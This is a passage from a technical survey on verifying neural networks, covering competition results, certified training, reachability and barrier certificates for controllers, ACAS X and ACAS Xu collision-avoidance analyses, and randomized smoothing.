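The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines optimised linear bounds with branch and bound, and runs on graphics processors. It also won in 2025, when seven tools competed (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). SuperSimple runs an attack and then computes the same kind of linear bounds, but does not use branch and bound. It found 85% as many counterexamples as the winner but only 27% as many proofs. Much of this gap is probably due to branch and bound, although the tools differ in other ways too. Attacks find most of the counterexamples that any tool finds, but proving safety usually takes more work.

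Vibecheck, a tool written largely by an AI coding agent, came second. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University made it over two months with Anthropic's Claude Code. It came within 56 instances of the winner, and none of its answers in the regular track incurred a penalty. The lack of penalties is good evidence for the tool, but it does not confirm that its proofs are correct, because the organisers penalise a claimed proof only if another tool produces a valid counterexample.

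The overall rate of 94% hides large differences between benchmarks. This table gives the winner's results on six of them.

| Networks | Parameters | Instances | Proofs | Counterexamples | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | about 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | about 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
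| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers with two-valued weights | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| VGG-16, a classifier of large photographs | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Almost a third of all the instances concern the tiny sentence classifiers, and the winner settled every one. Without them, its rate is 91%.

The number of parameters does not reliably predict how hard a network is to verify. The winner settled all 18 instances for the largest network but left 77 of 200 unresolved for transformers with less than a thousandth as many parameters. This is partly because the perturbation sets differ. Some of the VGG-16 instances allow changes to a single pixel, while others allow changes to every value in the picture. The transformers also contain operations that are harder to bound than a ReLU. Difficulty even depends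 on how a network is written down. Another benchmark, ReluSplitter, contains networks rewritten to compute exactly the same outputs but with more ReLUs that need splitting.

### How the instances are chosen

Whoever proposes a benchmark decides what goes into it, and a benchmark enters the regular track if at least half of the competing teams vote for it. The α,β-CROWN team proposed or helped to propose seven of the 24 benchmarks. They made the CIFAR-100 benchmark harder by removing every picture that plain CROWN could already verify. They also removed pictures from the transformer benchmark if they were easy to verify or if an attack on them succeeded.

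The proposers also make the networks themselves easier to verify. The transformers have only two or three layers and use a simpler operation in place of a standard one. A benchmark based on YOLO, a system for finding objects in pictures, replaces the main part of the network with a much smaller one. Many of the networks were trained to resist attacks.

One benchmark shows how much the choice of cases can affect the share a verifier settles. Konstantin Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on six image classifiers trained to be verifiable, using 10,000 test pictures for each and a limit of 1,000 seconds per picture. The verifier settled 95% of the 60,000 cases. For the competition, Kaulen selected 60 of these cases across four levels of difficulty, including 18 that had timed out. The winner settled 38 of the 60, or 63%, under a shorter average time limit.

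The competition is therefore a good way to compare tools, but its success rate does not predict how often verification would succeed on an arbitrary network. Bosman and colleagues point out that some networks now in use have billions of parameters, and that the verifiers they discuss do not scale to that size.

### Attacks from above, proofs from below

For any network and radius, accuracy under attack is an upper bound on the share of test pictures that no allowed change can make the network misclassify, and certified accuracy from a sound verifier is a lower bound. If a picture survives the attack but is not certified, it remains unknown whether some allowed change would make the network misclassify it.

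The table gives the results of Kaulen's full tests on the six classifiers. The radius is in steps out of 255. Tiny ImageNet is a collection of small pictures in 200 classes. The upper limit in the last column assumes that every picture on which the verifier timed out is safe.

| Pictures and radius | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Ran out of time | True share lies between |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
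| CIFAR-10, 2 steps | regular | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 66.04% and 72.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 2 steps | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 60.28% and 74.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8 steps | regular | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 35.49% and 36.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 8 steps | wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 34.60% and 35.92% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1 step | regular | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% | 27.81% and 30.17% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1 step | wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% | 28.35% and 32.36% |

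At 2 steps, the wide network has the lower certified accuracy but may still be the more robust network, because the ranges overlap. A ranking by certified accuracy partly reflects how easy the networks are to verify.

At 8 steps, the verifier settled nearly every case. The regular network classifies 57.19% of the pictures correctly, but only 35.49% have a certificate, and timeouts can explain at most 1.34 points of that gap. So for at least 20% of all test pictures, the network gives the right answer, but the verifier found a small change that makes the network get it wrong. These counterexamples are as conclusive as certificates, and they make the proofs for the other pictures more believable because the same method can find failures.

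The evidence is much less clear without certificates. Melis and colleagues trained a small network on CIFAR-10 by attacking it throughout training, a common defence called *adversarial training*. They used it as the "teacher" for a "student" network of the same design, which they also trained to be verifiable. They tested both networks with AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, at 8 steps.

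| | Standard accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 73.55% | 41.99% | about 0% |
| Student | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |

The student's true share lies between 35.84% and 36.69%, while the teacher's could be almost anything up to 41.99%. The teacher's certified accuracy of "about 0%" means that the verifier, given 1,000 seconds per picture, proved none of the first ten it tried. This does not show that those pictures are unsafe. The teacher may well be the better network in both respects, and larger networks trained against attacks score higher still. But a better attack could lower the teacher's 41.99%, whereas the student's 35.84% covers every attack within the radius.

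A certificate also covers only one picture and those close to it, so a deployed system would need a new proof for every picture it received to keep this guarantee. Branch and bound is rarely practical for this because it can take many minutes, but a Lipschitz check is fast enough.

### Training networks to be verifiable

The teacher's failure is typical because interval bounds usually widen at every layer of an ordinary network, and more precise bounds leave too many cases to split. *Certified training* addresses this by changing the network rather than the verifier.

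Training adjusts the weights to reduce the *loss*, a number that measures how wrong the network's answers are. Certified training uses the loss calculated from the worst outputs the interval bounds allow. This is at least as high as the loss under the worst real attack, so reducing it improves the guarantee. It also tightens the bounds, because the network learns weights that keep the intervals narrow. The researchers start with a radius of zero and increase it gradually, because training at the full radius from the start is unstable.

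Loose interval bounds have so far given the best results in training, although one might expect tighter bounds to work better. Melis and colleagues cite an explanation from earlier work: tighter bounds change more abruptly as the weights change, which makes the loss harder to reduce in small steps.

Intervals alone restrict the network too much, however, and reduce its accuracy on ordinary pictures. Recent methods therefore mix the interval loss with the loss under an actual attack. In a method called MTL-IBP, the mixture is

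α × (interval loss) + (1 − α) × (loss under attack)

where α is a weight between 0 and 1, unrelated to the slopes in α-CROWN. The attack loss is too low, because the attack may miss the worst input, and the interval loss is too high, because the bounds are loose. Their mixture is not a guaranteed bound on anything, but this does no harm: a separate verifier checks the finished network, and the certificates depend only on that check.

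Melis and colleagues use a similar mixture for their student. They replace the usual attack loss with one that trains the student to give attacked pictures the same scores that the teacher gives the unaltered ones. On Tiny ImageNet, they tested eight values of α, the weight on the interval loss, from 0.05 down to 0.0005. As α fell, standard accuracy and accuracy under attack both rose. Certified accuracy also rose at first, but then dropped sharply. A small weight on the interval loss is enough to keep a network verifiable, but if the weight is too small, far fewer inputs can be certified.

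The loss of accuracy on unaltered pictures depends on the task. On handwritten digits, Melis and colleagues' student is only 0.58 points less accurate than its teacher, and its certified accuracy is 93.98% when each pixel can change by up to 30% of its full range. The student loses 6.72 points on Tiny ImageNet at 1 step. On CIFAR-10 at 8 steps, it loses almost 20 points and misclassifies nearly half of all unaltered pictures, which would rule it out for most uses.

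Progress at the larger radius has been slow. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) carefully tuned older and newer methods, then compared the best combinations of standard and certified accuracy each could reach. On CIFAR-10 at 8 steps, interval training from 2021 had reached 34.97% certified accuracy. With better tuning, the same basic method reached 35.35%, and the newer MTL-IBP reached 35.27% with somewhat better standard accuracy. Gains have been clearer at smaller radii. On Tiny ImageNet at 1 step, certified accuracy rose from 17.87% with the 2021 interval training to 30.67% with MTL-IBP.

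These figures are probably somewhat too high, because researchers in this field commonly tune their training settings on the same test images they use to report results. Kaulen and colleagues did this to keep their results comparable with earlier ones, but when they repeated some experiments with a separate set of images for tuning, the results were almost always worse. Each certificate is still valid for its own image, but the share of certified images is likely to be lower on new ones.

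The proofs also take a lot of computing time. Kaulen and colleagues needed 1,311 hours to verify one set of MTL-IBP networks on CIFAR-10 at 2 steps, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per picture. Reducing the limit to 100 seconds cut the total to 208 hours and did not change which networks offered the best combinations of accuracy. They argue that the field should aim for networks that are quick to verify, instead of using ever longer time limits to certify a few more pictures.

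## Proofs about whole trajectories

Even if a network gives an acceptable output for every input in a region, the system it controls may be unsafe, because the network's outputs change its later inputs. Suppose a lane-keeping controller reads a car's distance *x* from the centre of the lane and moves the car by −2.2*x* at each step. It always steers towards the centre, so the property "if the car is on the left, steer right" holds for every input. But a car that starts 1 unit to the left moves to 1.2 units to the right, then 1.44 to the left, and after ten steps it is more than 6 units off. A controller that moves the car by −0.5*x* has the same property, but its car settles in the centre.

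An *open-loop* check covers single outputs, while a *closed-loop* check also includes the system's response. A closed-loop proof needs a model of the car, aircraft or pump as well as the controller, so the implementation gap also includes errors in the physical model.

### Reachability, forwards and backwards

A forward reachability calculation tracks the set of all possible states from step to step. For example, a system's state might be two numbers, such as the angle and speed of a pendulum. At each step, the state rotates 45 degrees around the origin and moves a fifth of the way towards it. Both numbers start between −1 and 1, and the system fails if the state is ever 10 or more units from the origin.

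Every trajectory spirals inwards, so the system is safe, but a verifier that stores each set as an upright box can't prove it. After one step, the true set is a smaller square standing on one corner. The smallest upright box around it extends 0.8 × √2, or about 1.13 units, from the centre in each direction, so it is larger than the starting box. The verifier continues from this new box, including corners that no trajectory can reach, and the box grows by another 13% at every step. After 16 steps, every real trajectory is within 0.04 units of the centre, but the box's corners are more than 10 units away, so the verifier has to return "unknown".

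A verifier that can store tilted squares can handle this example. But a neural network controller bends simple sets into complicated ones, so the verifier usually has to add some excess to the set at each step, and the next step enlarges that excess. *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study of a drug-delivery system, gives this as the reason closed-loop verifiers work only over a limited time. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) likewise notes that such tools consider a fixed period and can't guarantee safety beyond it.

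Disturbances also enlarge the set. If an opponent can push the state by up to *d* units in any direction at each step, the verifier has to extend the set by *d* each time. Sensor error affects the state through the controller, so the verifier must allow for every output the controller could give for any reading within the error bound of the true state. If the controller responds to each unit of error with half a unit of movement, an error of up to 2 units has the same effect as a push of up to 1 unit.

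*Backward reachability* starts from the failure states and computes which states could have led to them one step earlier, two steps earlier and so on. If none of these is a start state, the system is safe. With pushes of up to 1.8, a state at distance *r* from the centre can be at most 0.8*r* + 1.8 away after one step. To reach 10, it must already be at least 10.25 away, which is in the failure region. No safe state can therefore lead to failure, so the calculation ends after one step with a proof that the system stays safe for unlimited time.

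With pushes of up to 2.5, the boundary moves inwards instead, to 9.4, then 8.6, then 7.6. After seven steps it has passed some of the start states. An opponent who always pushes outwards can take the system from any of those to failure in seven steps.

### Lyapunov functions

A *Lyapunov function* can be used to prove that a system settles down, without calculating any trajectories. It is a quantity V(x), similar to energy, that is zero at the target state and positive everywhere else, and that falls along every trajectory until the system reaches that state. For the spiral without pushes, the squared distance from the centre works, because each step reduces it by 36%.

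Often the quantity falls only in part of the state space. Suppose *x* changes at the rate −x + x³. Then V = x² changes at the rate

2x(−x + x³) = −2x²(1 − x²)

This is negative for every *x* between −1 and 1 except 0, so every trajectory that starts in that range approaches 0. A trajectory that starts at 1.1 grows without bound. A system's *region of attraction* is the set of starting states from which it reaches its target. If V falls throughout the set where V is below some level *c*, that whole set is in the region. Sampling can also estimate the region, but it doesn't prove that the estimate is correct.

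The region above is valid only if nothing disturbs the system. The rate −x + x³ is never below −0.385 between −1 and 1, so an opponent who adds a constant 0.4 can push the state past 1 from anywhere in the region. To cover disturbances, a proof has to show that V falls even under the worst of them. Such a proof usually shows only that the state ends up near the target. In the spiral, a push of up to *d* can keep the state as far as 5*d* from the centre.

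The 2026 verification competition for neural networks included a Lyapunov benchmark for a small drone moving in two dimensions. Both the controller and the Lyapunov function V are neural networks, and verifiers check the stability conditions in randomly chosen rings where V lies between two values. Ladner and colleagues explain that the benchmark's proposers replaced the drone's equations of motion with a shallow network trained to approximate them, so that verifiers would only have to handle ReLUs. A proof on this benchmark therefore applies to the approximation, and extending it to the original equations would require a separate bound on the approximation error.

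### Barrier certificates

If the aim is only to avoid failure, the system doesn't have to settle anywhere. A *barrier certificate* is a function B(x) that draws a boundary no trajectory can cross. It has to meet three conditions:

1. B is zero or positive at every start state.
2. B is negative at every failure state.
3. From any state where B is zero or positive, every allowed disturbance leads to another such state.

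For the spiral with pushes of up to 1.8, a circle of radius 9 is such a boundary. A state on the circle moves inward to radius 0.8 × 9 = 7.2, and the strongest push returns it to exactly 9, so the system can never leave the circle. A suitable circle exists for any push smaller than 2, but an opponent with a stronger push can eventually make the system fail, so the safety margin against pushes is 2.

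A *control barrier function* is a version for systems whose controller is not fixed in advance. It requires every state inside the boundary to have at least one available action that keeps the system inside.

Finding a good boundary by hand is difficult, so researchers often train a neural network to represent it. According to *Simultaneous Synthesis and Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions* (2023), such a network may break the conditions between its training points even when its training error is zero. Its method divides the state space into boxes and uses linear bounds to check the conditions throughout each one. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) also uses linear bounds, because solvers for general logical formulas can handle only small networks and few state variables.

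### Why grids stop at a few dimensions

*Hamilton–Jacobi reachability* computes the boundary numerically. It gives each state a value that measures how close the system will come to failure if the controller always acts as well as possible and the disturbance as badly as possible. States with a positive value are safe. The standard method stores these values on a grid and updates them repeatedly until they stop changing.

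Grids therefore run into the state explosion problem. With 100 points per variable, a system with six state variables needs a trillion points, or 8 terabytes at eight bytes each. A drone with 12 state variables would need 10²⁴ points. A coarser grid takes less memory but leaves wider gaps between points, where the values are unknown.

### ACAS X: checking a table of advice

In the 1970s, after a series of mid-air collisions, the US Federal Aviation Administration began developing TCAS, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. ACAS X is the planned replacement. Its designers modelled the probable movements of two aircraft and put a large penalty on near collisions. They also put a small penalty on alerts, because pilots won't accept a system that interrupts them too often. A computer then worked out the advice with the lowest expected penalty for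 each point on a grid of possible encounters. In flight, the system interpolates between the nearest points. Minimizing the expected penalty under the assumed probabilities does not guarantee safety in every encounter.

Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) checked run 13, a development version of ACAS X for crewed aircraft, in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*. A near collision means two aircraft are within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. For each type of advice, the researchers worked out where the other aircraft, the *intruder*, would be safe.

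Suppose the advice is to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more. In the weakest response the model allows, the aircraft accelerates upwards at a quarter of gravitational acceleration until it reaches that rate, then holds it. This gives the aircraft's lowest possible path, a parabola followed by a straight line. If the intruder is always more than 100 feet below this path while the two aircraft are within 500 feet horizontally, there can be no near collision, even if the pilot climbs faster than required.

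The team used KeYmaera, a theorem prover for systems that combine decisions with continuous motion, to prove these regions safe for unlimited time. The proofs treat speeds, delays and accelerations as symbols, so they also apply to later versions of the table. According to *Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* (2022), the ACAS X proof took hundreds of hours of human work.

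The grid has seven dimensions, with between 25 and 187 values in each, which makes 648,591,384,375 points. Jeannin and colleagues compared the table's advice with the safe regions at every point. They counted a point as a counterexample if the table's advice was not provably safe but some other available advice was. For a pilot who reacts after three seconds, there were 15,160,434,734 counterexamples, or 2.3% of all points. The remaining 97.7% include encounters in which no advice was provably safe, such as those where the two aircraft were already too close to manoeuvre.

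In one counterexample, the aircraft with ACAS X is climbing at 3,000 feet per minute, and an intruder 4,000 feet ahead and 1,200 feet higher is descending at the same rate. If both continued, they would pass each other's altitude well before they met. But the table advises "do not climb". If the pilot levels off at once and the intruder keeps descending, about 20 seconds later the two are 67 feet apart vertically and less than a foot horizontally. Jeannin and colleagues traced the error largely to the table's poor estimate of when the aircraft would meet, and the developers began to improve that estimate.

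Many of the other counterexamples are less serious because the analysis assumed that the pilot would follow the first advice forever, whereas ACAS X can change it every second and often waits before giving strong advice. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, therefore allowed for a later correction. This reduced the counterexamples from about 15 billion to between 32 million and 899 million, depending on the assumed delays and accelerations. In these remaining cases, a later correction may come too late, although a different sequence of advice would provably have kept the aircraft apart. The developers had also independently found one of the faults in the paper by simulation.

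The comparison assumed perfect sensors and an intruder flying in a straight line. It also checked only the grid points, and interpolation between them can produce advice that none of the surrounding points gives. For this reason, Jeannin and colleagues call it a thorough test of the table, not a verification. The comparison took about eight days on 480 processor cores. Adding one variable with 45 values to the grid would increase that to about a year.

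An intruder that flies straight is a weak adversary. *Formally Verified Next-generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2022), a later paper on ACAS X, uses a logic for games, which can represent players with opposing aims.

### ACAS Xu: from single outputs to collisions

ACAS Xu is the version of ACAS X for uncrewed aircraft, and it advises turns instead of climbs. Its lookup table was so large that researchers proposed replacing it with the 45 neural networks that Reluplex later checked. The networks take up about a thousandth of the space. Verifiers check, for example, that the network advises a turn if an intruder is directly ahead and approaching. Each such property concerns a single output, so proving it doesn't establish that the aircraft will avoid each other.

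Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, tried to prove that too. They assumed favourable conditions, with perfect sensors, an aircraft that follows all advice exactly and at once, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. The system gives new advice every second, and each encounter starts with the two aircraft just outside its range of 60,760 feet.

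They added a step that rounds each state to a grid before the network sees it. The network then has only finitely many possible inputs, so a computer can simply run it on each one that matters, whatever its size or design. The search works backwards from collisions:

1. Divide all collision states into cells according to position, speeds, heading and previous advice. With the first grid there were 1,267,200 cells.
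2. For each cell, compute exactly which states one second earlier would lead into it if the aircraft followed that advice.
3. Run the networks on the rounded versions of those states, and keep only the states for which they really give that advice.
4. Repeat from the remaining states. If none are left, the cell is safe. If the search arrives at a valid start state, it has found a path to a collision.
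5. Replay that path on the original system without rounding. If no collision occurs, use a finer grid and try again.

Bak and Tran proved that this process eventually either shows that the rounded system is safe or finds a collision in the original one. Over the full range of speeds, it usually found a collision within a minute, and the original networks failed in the same encounters.

In one of these, the intruder is fast and the equipped aircraft is too slow to get out of its way, even though it starts turning as soon as the intruder comes into range. In another, the aircraft is already moving away from the intruder's path when the system turns it back into danger. A third lasts 159 seconds and is probably caused by a jump in one of the network's inputs. The angle to the intruder is measured from −180 to 180 degrees, so it jumps from one end of that range to the other when the intruder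 passes directly behind the aircraft. When this happened, a few seconds before the collision, the advice changed from a weak left turn to a strong right turn. A certificate for small changes in the inputs would not cover this jump, even though the aircraft had hardly moved.

When Bak and Tran restricted the equipped aircraft to speeds between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, they could prove the rounded system safe. The proof covered 3.7 million cases and took about 32 minutes. It applies to the original networks only if the aircraft also uses the rounding step, and it checks for collisions only once a second. At speeds from 950 to 1,000 feet per second, the search found another failure in the original system, at 964.

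An earlier proof by other researchers covered a simpler system, with both aircraft at fixed speeds and networks half as wide, and took 227 hours of processor time. For the same two speeds, Bak and Tran proved their larger system safe, with rounding, in about a minute.

They also ran 100 batches of 1.5 million random simulations for each of two kinds of encounter.

| Encounter | Average failures per 1.5 million simulations | Fastest equipped aircraft in a simulated failure | Fastest in a failure found by the backward search |
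|---|---|---|---|
| Both aircraft stay at the same altitude | 17.07 | 452 ft/s | 882 ft/s |
| The aircraft approach each other's altitude | 0.07 | 343 ft/s | 964 ft/s |

In the second kind of encounter, about one simulation in 21 million failed, so a single batch would usually have found no failures. The simulations also missed all failures at the higher speeds.

Neither study shows that equipment in service has these faults. Run 13 was still in development, and its designers were using the results to improve it. The neural networks were an early prototype. In a fielded system, the implementation may also differ from the specification. *Semi-automated Test Case Generation for ACAS X Implementation Validation* (2019) notes that separate organisations specify and implement ACAS X, and describes a way to generate tests that compare the implementation with the specification.

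Better networks wouldn't make a general proof possible either. Bak and Tran point out that a collision-avoidance system can fail if the intruder is faster and is trying to hit the aircraft. Any proof of safety therefore has to limit what the intruder can do, which is reasonable for ordinary traffic but not for an attacker.

### What the tools could prove in 2026

The ARCH-COMP competition has a category for physical systems controlled by neural networks. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes how four tools, CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach, performed on the same 12 benchmarks as the year before. All four compute forward reachable sets, using more flexible shapes than upright boxes where necessary. CROWN-Reach, for example, combines the linear bounds of α,β-CROWN with polynomial approximations of the physics.

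CORA attempted the most cases. It proved 14 of 23, found failures in seven and left two unresolved. The table shows results from six of the benchmarks.

| System | State variables | Time covered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car following another car | 6 | 5 s | all four tools proved it safe, in 0.1 to 3.2 seconds |
| Four-rotor drone | 12 | 5 s | CORA proved it in 33 seconds and CROWN-Reach in 58 minutes; JuliaReach could not |
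| Aeroplane | 12 | 2 s | three tools found a failure |
| Double pendulum, first controller | 4 | 1 s | CROWN-Reach proved it in 67 seconds and JuliaReach in 14 minutes; CORA could not |
| Pole balanced on a cart | 4 | 10 s | CORA proved it for a reduced set of start states |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 s | no tool proved it |

These tools can handle 12 variables because they follow one set of states instead of filling the whole space with a grid. But a large start set makes the errors grow faster, so the tools often have to split or shrink it. For the drone, CROWN-Reach split the start set into 1,024 pieces. JuliaReach succeeded only after making the range of each of six variables a hundred times narrower, which left a trillionth of the original volume. CORA's proof for the cart covers 40% of the range of each variable, or under 3% of the volume.

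The docking spacecraft has simpler physics than the drone, but its speed limit depends on its distance from the target, and Sasaki and colleagues think this nonlinear rule makes it hard to verify. The spacecraft appears stable in CORA's simulations, but the computed reachable set "explodes over time", much as the boxes did around the spiral. As with image classifiers, training can make verification easier. CORA took 412 seconds to verify an ordinary controller for a robot that has to get around an obstacle, and 2.3 seconds to verify one trained for robustness.

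Even a definite answer from the tools can depend on small modelling choices. Three tools proved that a controller brings a pendulum into the required range in time. The fourth, immrax, found that the controller fails, because immrax treats it as acting continuously, while in the benchmark it acts every 0.05 seconds.

Another benchmark is a simplified form of ACAS X in which the pilot may choose among several accelerations after each piece of advice. In one case the aircraft starts about 130 feet above the intruder, descending at 22.5 feet per second. CORA and CROWN-Reach both proved that the two aircraft stay more than 100 feet apart in altitude if the pilot always chooses the middle acceleration. Both also found that the aircraft come closer than that if the pilot always chooses the acceleration that brings them together. The specification requires a proof for every sequence of choices,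 and neither rule covers them all.

The benchmarks allow for little interference by an opponent. The benchmark for a simple wheeled vehicle includes an unknown error in its acceleration, but of at most 0.0001 units. JuliaReach treated this error as constant during each run, so its proof doesn't cover an opponent who varies it. The controllers are also small, with at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers.

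Proofs based on barriers avoid the time limit. *Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2024) introduces Cersyve, a method for building and checking them. The method replaces the Hamilton–Jacobi grid with a neural network trained to give the value of any state. The Cersyve benchmark in the 2026 neural network competition has nine control tasks. Each combines the controller, the physics and the learned certificate into a single network that an ordinary verifier can check.

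The verifier has to show that every state the certificate marks as safe obeys the safety constraints, and that the system never leaves this set. Both must hold over an entire bounded state space instead of a small set of start states, and a successful proof covers unlimited time. So far, the tasks have only two to six state variables. One task involves a robot dog, for which the researchers trained a network to predict how the robot moves under its controller, so a proof applies to the real robot only as far as those predictions are accurate.

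## Sampling and statistical guarantees

Testing by sampling means running the system on randomly chosen inputs and counting the failures. This requires no bounds, barriers or equations of motion, so it works on systems far too large for the verifiers described so far. But the count supports only claims about how common failures are, and an adversary doesn't choose inputs at random.

### What a clean run of tests shows

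Suppose a share *p* of all inputs makes a system fail, and a tester draws *n* inputs independently at random. The chance that all of them pass is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is about 5% when *p* is 3/n. So if all *n* pass, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the failing share is below about 3/n. This limit is 0.3% after a thousand passing tests and 0.0003% after a million. It doesn't depend on the number of possible inputs, so sampling works for input spaces of any size.

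Sampling can't rule out adversarial examples. A CIFAR-10 image has about 10^3,780 versions if each value can move by up to 8 steps. If a million random versions all pass, there may still be about 3 × 10^3,774 that fail, and an attacker needs only one. To bring that number below one, the tester would need about three samples for every possible version, which is more work than checking them all.

The failing share is the right measure when inputs go wrong by chance, as with electrical noise in a sensor. When an opponent chooses the inputs, the risk depends on whether any failing input exists and how hard it is to find. The limit also applies only to inputs drawn in the same way as the test inputs. A million clean tests on daytime photographs provide no limit for photographs taken at night.

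### Randomized smoothing

*Randomized smoothing* uses random samples to produce a guarantee against every small perturbation, but the guarantee is for a modified classifier. The modified classifier adds random noise to many copies of a picture, labels each copy with the original classifier, and returns the most common label. The noise changes each pixel value independently, by an amount drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.

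Earlier researchers had proved guarantees for this method, but Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the strongest one possible without further knowledge of the original classifier. Let *p* be a lower bound on the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common label. If *p* is above ½, the smoothed classifier gives the same answer for every picture within a Euclidean distance of

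R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ⁻¹, the inverse normal function, gives the point, in standard deviations from the mean, below which a share *p* of a normal distribution lies. Its value is 0 for p = 0.5, 1 for p = 0.84 and 2.33 for p = 0.99. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, the radius is 0.25 × 2.33, or 0.58. This is the two-class form of the result, but it is also safe for more classes because it treats all the other labels as a single class.

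We can see why the formula holds by treating the noisy copies as a cloud of points centred on the picture. When an opponent moves the picture, the cloud moves with it. If we know only that 99% of the original cloud has the right label, the worst case is that the other 1% lies entirely on the side the cloud is moving towards, behind a flat boundary at right angles to the movement. That boundary must be 2.33 standard deviations, or 0.58 units, from the centre, because 1% of a normal distribution lies beyond that point. As the cloud moves, more of it crosses the boundary, but the right label keeps its majority until the centre gets there. Cohen and colleagues prove that no other arrangement of labels would let the opponent remove that majority with a smaller move. If the right label's original share is at least *p*, its share after a move of length *d* is at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), where Φ is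 the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

The cloud may still contain a vast number of adversarial examples for the original classifier, but they change the vote only if they make up a large enough share of the cloud. The certificate therefore depends on a probability, which sampling can estimate, rather than on whether any adversarial example exists.

### How many samples a radius takes

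Cohen and colleagues use 100 noisy copies of each picture to guess the most common label, then 100,000 new copies to calculate *p*. They limit the chance of an invalid certificate to 0.001 per picture. If *p* is ½ or less, the program abstains.

Even when all *n* tested copies get the same label, *p* stays slightly below 1, because a few of the untested copies might get another label. With error chance α, the bound is α^(1/n), and setting α to 0.05 gives the 3/n rule again. The table shows the resulting radii for α = 0.001 and σ = 0.25.

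| Noisy copies, all with the same label | Lower bound *p* | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 0.62 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 0.80 |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 0.95 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9999931 | 1.09 |

These are the largest radii the method can certify at this noise level, even for a classifier that gives every picture the same label and so can't be fooled. More noise allows larger radii but hides more of the picture. In Cohen and colleagues' tests on ImageNet, a collection of large photographs in 1,000 classes, the smoothed classifier was right on 67% of unaltered pictures at σ = 0.25 and on 44% at σ = 1.

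*LipNeXt* (2026), a paper on Lipschitz certificates for very large models, argues that a method that sometimes issues false certificates is unsuitable for security-critical uses, even if the rate is below 0.1%, and that lowering the rate takes many more samples. The first objection is fair if a single error is unacceptable. The second is less serious than it sounds, because with 100,000 unanimous copies, cutting the error chance from one in a thousand to one in a billion reduces the radius only from 0.95 to 0.88. The errors also come from the defender's own random noise, so an opponent who can't predict that noise can't aim for them.

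A more practical weakness is that an attacker can make the system abstain. A perturbation slightly smaller than the certified radius may leave the right label with just over half the vote. The smoothed classifier's true answer is still correct, but a limited number of samples can't establish which label is ahead, so the system abstains. Cohen and colleagues point out this weakness and suggest certifying a smaller radius, within which the right label keeps a clear lead.

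### Results on ImageNet

The formula assumes nothing about the original classifier, so researchers can use any model. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) combined two existing models without retraining either. A diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove noise, cleans each noisy copy, and an ordinary classifier then labels it. They certified 71% of ImageNet pictures at radius 0.5, 14 percentage points more than any earlier method.

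*DensePure* (2022) uses the same two models but cleans each copy several times and takes a vote. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025), Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues observed that the cleaned copies can differ noticeably from the original picture. They looked for noise that led to especially misleading copies and trained the classifier on those copies. The table shows the share of pictures that each method classified correctly and certified, using the best noise level for each radius.

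| Method | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 | Radius 2 | Radius 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | 49% | 37% | 19% | 12% |
| *DensePure*, 2022 | 77.8% | 67.0% | 42.2% | 25.8% |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2025 | 74% | 64% | 40% | 29% |

The small differences between the last two rows mean little, because Hedayatnia and colleagues tested only 100 pictures, which gives their figure of 74% a margin of error of about 9 points either way. Progress since 2019 is still clear, and it involves networks far too large for exact verifiers. The diffusion model in the 2025 work has 552 million parameters, about four times as many as the largest network in the 2026 verification competition.

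The certified radii are small for images this large. Within radius 0.5, an attacker can change one value by half its full range. A 224 by 224 pixel image has 150,528 values, and an attacker who changes them all equally can move each by only about a third of a step out of 255. An 8-step change to every value, the standard allowance on CIFAR-10, has a length of about 12, which is 24 times the certified radius.

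Certificates also take a lot of computing. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds on a single graphics card to certify one ImageNet picture. *RRISE* (Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues, 2026) calculates that certifying all 50,000 pictures in a standard ImageNet test set at that speed would take more than 1,500 hours. A prediction without a certificate took only 0.15 seconds with 100 noisy copies, but the program abstained on 12% of pictures. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%.

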